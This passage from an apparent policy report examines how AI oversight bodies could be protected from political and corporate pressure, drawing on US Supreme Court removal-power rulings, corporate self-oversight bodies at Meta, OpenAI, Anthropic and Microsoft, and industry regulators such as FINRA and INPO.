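Other organisations and states took over some of the committee's work. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint advice, and so did a group of north-eastern states, which recommended COVID-19 vaccines for all infants aged 6 to 23 months and all adults. Several states rewrote laws that had tied pharmacists' powers or insurance cover to the federal committee. The insurers' main lobby group promised that, until the end of 2026, its members would cover every vaccine recommended as of 1 September 2025.

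The old committee's judgements kept much of their influence after its members lost their seats, because doctors, states and insurers still trusted them. This limited the damage, but it left Americans with advice that varied by state, and the insurers' promise was voluntary and temporary. It would be harder to find substitutes for a dismissed AI panel if only its members had access to companies' unreleased models.

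### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Advisers such as the vaccine committee's members always had weak legal protection, but members of American regulatory commissions had much stronger protection until 29 June 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the president. Congress later created dozens of similar agencies.

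In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving the kind of cause the law required. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court sided with the president, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be able to remove those who exercise it on his behalf. In his view, the FTC plainly exercises that power because it writes binding rules, investigates and judges companies, and takes them to court under some 80 statutes. The majority overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

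Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had relied on that decision for ninety years, and that presidents already had other ways to influence commissions, such as choosing the chair and shaping the budget. She listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The rule on party balance is also much weaker now. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) noted that a president can now remove commissioners from the other party and leave their seats empty.

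On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents. The majority found that he had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. It also upheld the rule that a president needs cause to remove a governor, and said that the cause must meet a "substantial threshold". Otherwise, Roberts wrote, governors would know that any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and this would affect how they voted.

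The majority justified the exception mainly by history. The first Congress had chartered a national bank in 1791 and put it under directors whom the president did not control, and the Federal Reserve follows that tradition. Justice Elena Kagan had already called this kind of distinction a "puzzle" in 2025, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025), because the Federal Reserve's independence had the same legal basis as that of other agencies. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The economic case for limiting a government's discretion may apply just as well to AI, but the historical argument does not, because AI regulation has no precedent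 from 1791.

### What this leaves for an AI regulator

A federal AI regulator that could block models or fine developers would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its leaders from dismissal. This matters little for the three bills before Congress in December 2026, since each would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already dismiss. But it rules out the more independent AI agency that many advocates had in mind.

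The president's influence over AI policy at the FTC was already visible days after the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, when the commission issued a policy statement claiming that its founding law could override some state AI laws. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) found that the statement closely followed the administration's AI agenda. The ruling cannot fully explain this, because the commission had already been without Democratic members for over a year.

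According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require Senate consent for appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote. It can also prescribe procedures and take powers back.

Suppose an AI board has seven seats, with at most four members from one party, and needs five votes to act. If the president dismissed the three members from the other party, the board would be one vote short until the Senate confirmed someone new. As with the board proposed for an AGI project, the shortage would deter the president only if work stopped without the board's approval. If models could go ahead unless the board objected, the dismissals would leave the board unable to stop them, which might be what the president wanted. The rule would also be a weaker deterrent when the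 president's party controlled the Senate. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act, which would be a serious fault in a body that had to stop a dangerous model within days.

The ruling may still allow protection from dismissal for members of bodies with less power. The Court distinguished agencies that act against private parties from those that only investigate and inform Congress. If a panel only tested models and reported to legislators, its members might therefore keep their protection, but the panel could not block anything. Congress could perhaps also send appeals to a specialised court, since the justices did not decide whether judges on bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection. State governments have more freedom because the ruling concerns the president's powers, not those of governors.

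### Should elected leaders be able to dismiss experts?

Voters cannot remove a regulator directly, but they can remove a president who has the power to do so. A president without that power can blame the experts for a bad decision, the experts can point to their legal mandate, and nobody loses office. Roberts made this argument in *Slaughter*, saying that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

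Officials who are protected from dismissal may still face political pressure. Roberts argued that shielding an agency from the president often makes it more dependent on Congress, whose committees control its budget and can summon its leaders. Kagan had made a similar point as a law professor in 2001. Companies can also gain influence over a protected agency, especially when it needs their knowledge. Caruso (2026) complains in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that protection had let officials set policy and judge disputes affecting millions of people with "no meaningful check on their power".

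Long terms also keep people appointed by one elected government in office under later ones. Cook's term runs until 2038. Members of an AI committee who were appointed when models were much weaker could still be making decisions in a very different world, perhaps after voters had twice chosen a different policy. Their decisions would also depend on what people value, as NICE's threshold for paying for drugs does. Examples include whether to accept a small risk of disaster in return for faster medical research, and whether to hold back a model while a rival country releases its own.

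Defenders of independence usually reply that the mandate can be narrow. The Bank of England does not set its own inflation target, and the embryo authority cannot extend the fourteen-day limit. For AI, elected politicians could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave a panel to judge whether a particular model exceeds that level. This answers much of the objection about values, provided the politicians define the level specifically. If they told the panel only to keep AI "safe", it would have to make the value judgements itself.

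A published goal also lets the public check the experts' work, but this is much easier for inflation, which statisticians report every month, than for the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the law allowed AI to pose a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year, and a careless panel let the risk reach one in a hundred. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 99 per cent under the lawful risk (0.999¹⁰) and 90 per cent under the higher one (0.99¹⁰). A decade without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the panel had done its job. Voters would have to judge it by indirect evidence, such as near misses and the quality of its reasoning, which makes the case for protecting AI experts weaker than the case for protecting central bankers.

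Politicians can also overrule a decision without dismissing anyone. A British chancellor can direct the Monetary Policy Committee in an emergency, and Canada's finance minister has been able to give the central bank a written, public directive since 1967, though none has ever done so. An override changes one decision and shows who is responsible for it, whereas a dismissal affects every later decision, because the remaining members want to keep their seats. In the United States, an override by Congress is harder because the president can veto it, and overturning the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

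Congress could give the president a public override of this kind over an AI board, so that a refusal stood unless the president signed a statement accepting the risk. But a president who can dismiss the members at will could get the same result less publicly. To make dismissals of inspectors general more public, Congress requires the president to give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing these officials, who investigate waste and abuse inside departments. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving either. A judge later found that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

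## Committees that companies create to oversee themselves

Several technology companies have set up committees to give experts power over their products without waiting for a government to do so. But a company that creates a committee can usually abolish it, cut off its money or ignore it, and has most reason to do so when the committee is about to refuse something valuable.

Self-binding is a form of credible commitment in which a company restrains itself by acting now to make a later choice difficult or impossible. Suppose a company announces that a safety committee can delay any release. A year later, the committee wants to hold back a new model for three months, which would cost the company $2 billion in sales. If dissolving the committee would cost only $300 million in bad publicity and lost staff, the company gains by dissolving it, so outsiders have little reason to believe the promise.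 To make the promise credible, the company must make breaking it cost more than $2 billion, or let someone else decide whether to dissolve the committee.

Lawyers have several tools for this, which differ mainly in who can undo them:

- A charter sets out how a company chooses its directors and what they may do. Directors and shareholders can normally amend it together.
- A special share carries particular rights, such as electing some of the directors, often without any claim on profits. The company usually needs the holder's consent to change those rights.
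- A trust holds money or shares for a stated purpose. Trustees manage it under an agreement that also fixes who can change its terms.
- A contract binds the company to another party, but the two of them can rewrite it whenever both want to.
- An agreement with a public authority, such as a state attorney general, gives an official outside the company grounds to sue if the company breaks it.

When the news agency Reuters sold stock to the public in 1984, it gave trustees a special share that let them outvote everyone else if a single owner tried to take control. The trustees still had this power in 2008, but they let the Thomson family's company buy Reuters, partly because they doubted that Reuters would stay strong on its own.

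### Councils without legal protection

Google used none of these tools for its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced on 26 March 2019. The council had eight outside members, who were to meet four times that year and advise on matters such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. On 4 April, before the council had met, Google added a note to its original blog post saying that it was ending the council.

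The only leverage members of a council like this have is to resign in public. Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for three years. In June 2022, it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, *How to design an AI ethics board*). Axon then paused the project. Resigning put pressure on the company, but the members could do it only once. Axon's next council had the narrower job of giving feedback on a limited number of products.

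### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta tried harder to make its promise believable. After a series of scandals, the company (then called Facebook) set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to remove. In 2019 it put $130 million into a trust, with no right to take the money back, and it added another $150 million in 2022. The trustees pay the board's members and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for ruling against Meta.

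Meta's Oversight Board chooses its cases from appeals by users and requests from Meta. If it rules that a post must stay up or come down, Meta has to comply unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but may refuse them.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), counts more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the board's count, Meta had adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, reports that Meta has kept its promise to uphold the decisions. It also credits the board with several policy changes. For example, Meta now tells users which rule they have broken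 and has a protocol for wars and other emergencies. These figures come from people with an interest in the board's reputation, and "in part" can cover a very small change.

Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations, as a case from Cambodia shows. In 2023 the board ruled on a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without asking the board for a formal opinion. These changes affected far more posts than all of the board's rulings combined, and the board later criticised them as hasty.

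The board's 200 decisions since its first rulings in January 2021 average about three a month, on platforms with billions of users. Its influence therefore depends mostly on advice that Meta is free to reject. An AI company that copied this division of powers would let its board rule on individual chatbot answers but only advise on whether to release the model.

Funding is the other limit on the board. Meta cannot take back the money it has already given the trust, but the trust will eventually spend it. In 2025 a spokesperson for the board said that Meta had committed at least $35 million a year through 2027. Unless Meta has promised more since then, the board will soon be asking the company it judges for more money.

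### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the charity's board kept control of it under the company's founding documents. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. The directors' legal duty was to the charity's mission of making sure that AI benefits humanity.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

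OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive by majority vote and appoint a replacement, and nobody could overrule it. But it could not make the staff stay. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a great deal. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's computers, while Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could have continued the work with the same people. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior lacks real authority because it lacks information. OpenAI's directors had that problem too, since former members testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, but better information would not have kept the engineers from leaving.

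The directors also weakened their position by giving almost no reasons. Employees had to choose between trusting a chief executive they knew and believing a one-line accusation, and the directors could not cite any dangerous decision they had prevented.

People still dispute whether the former directors judged Altman correctly. Journalists reported that safety was among the directors' concerns, but a law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that they dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal. The firm was working for a company that Altman again led, though it did interview the former directors.

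### OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

In 2024 OpenAI gave a smaller group, its Safety and Security Committee, the power to stop the release of a model over safety concerns. This is far less drastic than the power to dismiss the chief executive. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent the committee could be when all four of its members also sat on OpenAI's board of directors. However, Altman, who had belonged to an earlier version of the committee, was no longer a member.

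A year later the committee acquired an outside enforcer. OpenAI wanted to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Because a charity controlled the business, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was registered, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop the change. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it, on several conditions:

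- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes all of the company's directors.
- The safety committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk limits would allow the model out.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he can observe the company's meetings.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' profits.

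These terms are harder to undo than a company policy because OpenAI would have to persuade two elected officials to change them. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI try this if the structure lowers its share price when it goes public. He also pointed out that nearly every director of the foundation sits on the company's board. The same few people are therefore supposed to both press for growth and restrain it.

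Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee has ever used its veto. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell reporters whether it had halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, but this does not show that the committee used its veto, since managers can stop work for their own reasons. A committee might also change a decision without formally refusing anything, if managers drop a plan because they expect it to object, but the public cannot distinguish such a committee from one that approves everything.

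### The panel on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft also used a contract to give experts decision power. Under their original deal, OpenAI's board could end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. If the panel had confirmed one, Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue and some of its access to OpenAI's research.

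The panel would have worked like an arbitrator in a commercial dispute. It could not have stopped a model or ordered safeguards, and its verdict mattered because money depended on it. In April 2026 the companies changed their deal again, so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of what its technology achieves. This removed the question with the most money at stake before the panel had anything to decide. Nobody outside the two companies had a right to object, which is the usual weakness of relying on a contract to protect the public.

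### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic combined a trust with special shares. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 announcement of the structure, notes that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Registering as a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust was meant to add that accountability. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms.

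The trust owns a single share, called Class T, which pays nothing. The share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its shares went on sale to the public. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), which draws on the same filing.

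The trustees therefore could not themselves forbid the release of a model they thought too dangerous. They could urge the directors to stop it, and replace the directors they had appointed if those directors refused. The new majority could then order the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to hold the model back, or dismiss him. That might take weeks, although Anthropic must warn the trust before certain major actions. It would also require a full board. In October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but it had left one empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and so lacked the majority that was its main source of power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that this left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, and that the chief executive could break a tie.

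The seven co-founders own another special share, Class F, through a company of their own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the company. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company. Together the founders therefore own 1.68 billion of roughly 17 billion shares, or about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding, which would leave the founders with about 2 per cent of Anthropic and the same 50.1 per cent of the votes.

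If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so an outside buyer could not replace them all at once.

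The trust's power has no end date, but others can change it. Under the 2023 design, the trustees could agree changes with either the board or the shareholders, or a large enough majority of shareholders could make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" because the structure was an experiment that might go wrong. The majority required was to rise as the trust gained power. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms that outsiders could not read. The agreement was still secret shortly before the filing, when Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), translated from the Wall Street Journal, called the trust opaque.

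The filing changed who can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can now do so together. Employees have their own class of shares, which votes on only a few matters. Outside investors could presumably do little without the founders. This protects the trustees from outside investors, but not from the people whose decisions they would be trying to change.

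The trust's membership has also changed. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who leads a global health organisation, remained in October 2026. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, who founded a centre for research on AI alignment, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. The other trustees at that point were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership may suit a group whose main job is to choose directors, provided somebody it trusts can tell it when a model is dangerous.

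### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft keeps its reviewers inside the company. Under its Sensitive Uses process, they consider proposed uses of AI that could do serious harm, reason from earlier cases and refer the hardest proposals to the chief executive. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including 450 in the most recent year, about twelve times as many as Meta's Oversight Board decides. The only refusal he mentions was of real-time facial recognition for police body cameras.

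The reviewers are Microsoft employees, so they can see a product early, while changes are still cheap, without negotiating for access. But they have no protection if the chief executive disagrees with them. The number of cases shows that the process is busy. To judge whether it restrains the company, an outsider would need to know how many products the reviews changed and how much money those changes cost.

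### How the committees compare

| Body | Power | Who appoints the members | Money | Who can remove the members or end the body | Tested in open conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council (2019) | Advice only | Google | None of its own | Google | Yes, and Google dissolved it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on single posts, advice on policy | Trustees, with the board | A trust that Meta tops up | Trustees, for misconduct | Yes. Meta obeys rulings but rejects some advice |
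| OpenAI's board (2023) | Dismissing the chief executive | The board itself | OpenAI's investors and customers | The board itself | Yes, and it reversed its decision |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Halting a release | The OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | The foundation, within the 2025 terms | Unknown, as its proceedings are confidential |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel | Verifying a claim to have built AGI | No published rules | No published rules | The two companies | No |
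| Anthropic's trust | Electing and removing most directors | The trustees | No stake in Anthropic's profits | Founders and employees together can overrule it | No |
| Microsoft's review | Approving or refusing uses, subject to the chief executive | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | One known refusal |

Meta's Oversight Board is the only one of these committees with a long public record of deciding against its company, but its binding decisions also cost the company least. Removing a post costs Meta almost nothing, while holding back a frontier model could cost an AI developer billions, so Meta's compliance is weak evidence that an AI developer would comply too. Most committees with power over larger decisions have not used it publicly. An exception is OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman as CEO in 2023 but agreed to reinstate him less than a week later.

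### Is self-binding worth having?

Companies defend these committees partly by arguing that legislation is slow. Yoshino and Lemos, who also want new laws, argue that by the time legislators respond to one technology, companies have moved on to the next. Anthropic argues that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the public cannot bargain over the risk of a catastrophe, so somebody inside the company should have a reason to take that risk seriously.

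*Trump v. Slaughter* has strengthened the case for these committees, since the president can now dismiss most federal regulators but not Anthropic's trustees or the members of Meta's board. Gadinis emphasizes the ruling, but he still wants outside auditors to check that companies follow their own procedures, which he says nobody independent does now. He thinks the procedures themselves already resemble those that governments later copy.

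Critics disagree about what is wrong with these bodies, and some think they are too weak. Yoshino and Lemos complain that Anthropic's trust works in near-total secrecy and that its trustees serve only one-year terms. They would give such a body funding that the company cannot withdraw, give its members fixed terms and protection from dismissal without cause, and require it to publish the reasons for its decisions.

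Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, worry about the opposite danger. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Counter-boycotts followed, seven American states sold investments in Unilever, and Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of its market value over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and let the licensee sell in Israel permanently. Fried and Reiter think the board hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. They think OpenAI's directors did the same in 2023, because the people most concerned about safety then left.

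The financial part of this argument is weak, since Unilever's shares had other troubles at the time, including a failed bid for a large consumer health business. No one knows how safe OpenAI would have been if its directors had never acted. But in both cases the overseers had a strong legal position and lost to people with more practical power. Charters and trusts can stop a company from dismissing its overseers, but they cannot make its staff stay, its partners keep supplying computers or its customers keep buying.

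Fried preferred Anthropic's trust because, as he understood it in June 2026, a large majority of investors could abolish it. He expected this threat to keep the trustees from going too far. His reasoning holds only if whoever can override the trustees can tell good refusals from bad ones. Suppose seven in ten of a guardian's refusals are good, but all ten are expensive. Shareholders who override every expensive refusal would cancel the seven good ones along with the three bad ones. Founders and employees may be better judges than investors because they know more about the models. But they also own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 the employees backed the chief executive.

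A company could reduce this problem by making refusals smaller and more routine. A committee that often asks for another week of testing, and publishes its reasons, lets employees and investors learn over time whether its judgement is good. OpenAI's directors had no such record when they first used their power publicly, and they used it in the most extreme way available to them. But Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's other teams may check for danger less carefully if they think a committee will do it.

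Even a committee whose refusals were always obeyed would restrain only one company. If it held back a dangerous model while a competitor released a similar one, the first company would lose sales and the public would still face most of the danger. Anthropic seems to accept this. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too. An industry-wide slowdown would require rules covering every major developer, which could come from a government or from a body such as the joint standards organisation that AI companies are planning.

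## Industry-funded regulators under public supervision

A self-regulatory organisation is funded by an industry and makes and enforces rules for all of it, usually under the supervision of a public agency. It can restrain competing companies at the same time, which a committee inside one company cannot do. Trade associations also depend on members' fees, but they exist to promote their members' interests, and a company that dislikes an association's code of conduct can leave. A state agency, by contrast, employs public officials and gets its powers directly from legislation. Governments use self-regulatory organisations partly because an industry can pay specialists more than a government would, and partly because people in the industry often know best where the problems are.

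### How FINRA gets its power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and over 600,000 people who work for them. It is a private non-profit funded by member fees, and it writes rules, licenses brokers and watches for insider trading (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Congress first allowed associations of this kind in 1938 and made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers in 1983. Brokers have no rival association to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer trade for the public.

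The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA's rules and punishments. When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a proposal with the SEC, which asks for public comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve or reject the proposal and can extend this to 240. If it misses the final deadline, the rule takes effect. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

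To punish a firm, FINRA's staff bring a case before a panel, usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA has no subpoena power, but it gets documents because it can bar anyone who refuses to hand them over.

Compulsory membership makes FINRA's fines effective. If a firm can gain $10 million by breaking a rule and FINRA catches one in four such breaches, the fine must exceed $40 million ($10 million ÷ 0.25) to make cheating unprofitable. A voluntary association could not collect that much, because the firm would resign first.

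FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry, but this doesn't fully determine who controls the board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board slowly loses sight of the public's priorities.

### FINRA's record

In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly over system failures and misleading information. This was FINRA's largest penalty up to that time, about 7 per cent of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year. So FINRA does punish prominent members, though Robinhood was growing fast enough to absorb the cost.

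FINRA's treatment of individual brokers looks weaker. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and previous offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Around half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of these found another in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred more of the offenders. But the study was possible only because FINRA makes advisers' disciplinary histories public.

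The worst failure was at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which owned the Nasdaq stock market and was supposed to police its dealers. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares therefore lost at least $250 to the gap, when the loss might have been $125. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce its rules. It made the association spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

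Two outside economists exposed the scheme, and a public agency forced the reforms. The association had done little, although its staff worked much more closely with the dealers than the economists or the agency did. But public agencies miss frauds too. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business over sixteen years and did not uncover his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history. FINRA missed it as well, and a review for its board found that it had also mishandled early warnings about Allen Stanford's huge fraud.

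### How the accountants' club became a regulator

A private body can also gain authority when a public agency refuses to recognise its work. Gadinis, the law professor who wants outside auditors for AI companies, takes his model from accounting. In 1973, professional bodies from several countries set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. Its members worked part-time, and Gadinis says it was a "club" for its first 25 years.

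The committee wanted foreign companies that sold shares in New York to be able to use its international standards, which only the SEC could allow. These companies had to redo their accounts under American rules and would gladly have used the international standards instead. The SEC would not accept the standards unless the committee changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. Most members of the board worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. The European Union required listed companies to use the standards from 2005, and the SEC began accepting them from foreign companies in 2007. Gadinis counts more than 140 jurisdictions that now require them. The United States still uses its own private board for American companies.

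Separation from the accounting firms did not protect the new board from governments. In October 2008, with banks failing, European politicians threatened to write their own exemption from its rules on falling asset prices. Within days, the board skipped its normal public consultation and changed the rules to let banks avoid reporting some losses. The following year, securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, set up a monitoring board. It approves the appointment of the foundation's trustees, who choose the standard-setters, but it cannot rewrite a standard. Gadinis likes this limit because it gives politicians a say over membership only. The 2008 episode suggests that the limit may not be enough to protect the standard-setters, since a government can pressure them without a formal vote if it is able to stop using their standards.

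### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined, although INPO had no legal power over its members and no public supervisor.

INPO sends teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. It keeps each plant's grade from the public, but the chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. In his 1994 study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other" because another bad accident at any plant could have shut down the whole industry, so a poor grade at one company was a concern for all of them.

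Federal rules require operators of American nuclear plants to carry property damage insurance. The mutual company that insures the plants made INPO membership a condition of cover and took INPO's grades into account when setting premiums.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a harsh assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. The company could no longer ignore INPO, because it needed to satisfy the commission before it could restart the reactors.

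American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some credit, but so do stricter federal rules and better management after years of losses. Neither INPO nor federal inspectors noticed that acid was eating into the steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The damage developed over several years, and the acid had eaten almost through the lid by the time workers found it in 2002.

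Most nuclear companies were also local monopolies, which made it unusually easy for them to help each other. A company in Georgia lost no customers when it taught one in Illinois how to run a safer plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would give up an advantage by teaching each other.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but around 1970 the companies issuing the bonds began paying instead. American rules also limited many banks and funds to highly rated bonds, so which bonds they could buy depended on the opinions of private agencies. Congress did not give the SEC a real system for supervising the agencies until 2006.

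A bank selling mortgage bonds could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. Strict agencies therefore lost business to their rivals. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis.

FINRA also depends on fees from the companies it oversees, but a broker cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. In the ratings case, the danger came mainly from letting companies choose their rating agency. AI developers could likewise choose the most lenient tester if several approved testers competed for their business, even if all of them met the same minimum qualifications.

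### Hassabis's framework and the Treasury plan

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body like FINRA under federal oversight. Hassabis published it on 14 July 2026, two weeks after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the funding, since good researchers and large-scale testing are expensive.

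The plan would work in two stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks that define a frontier model. Companies with such models voluntarily submit them for up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception.
2. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States. This applies to foreign and open models too, while weaker models from universities and start-ups stay exempt.

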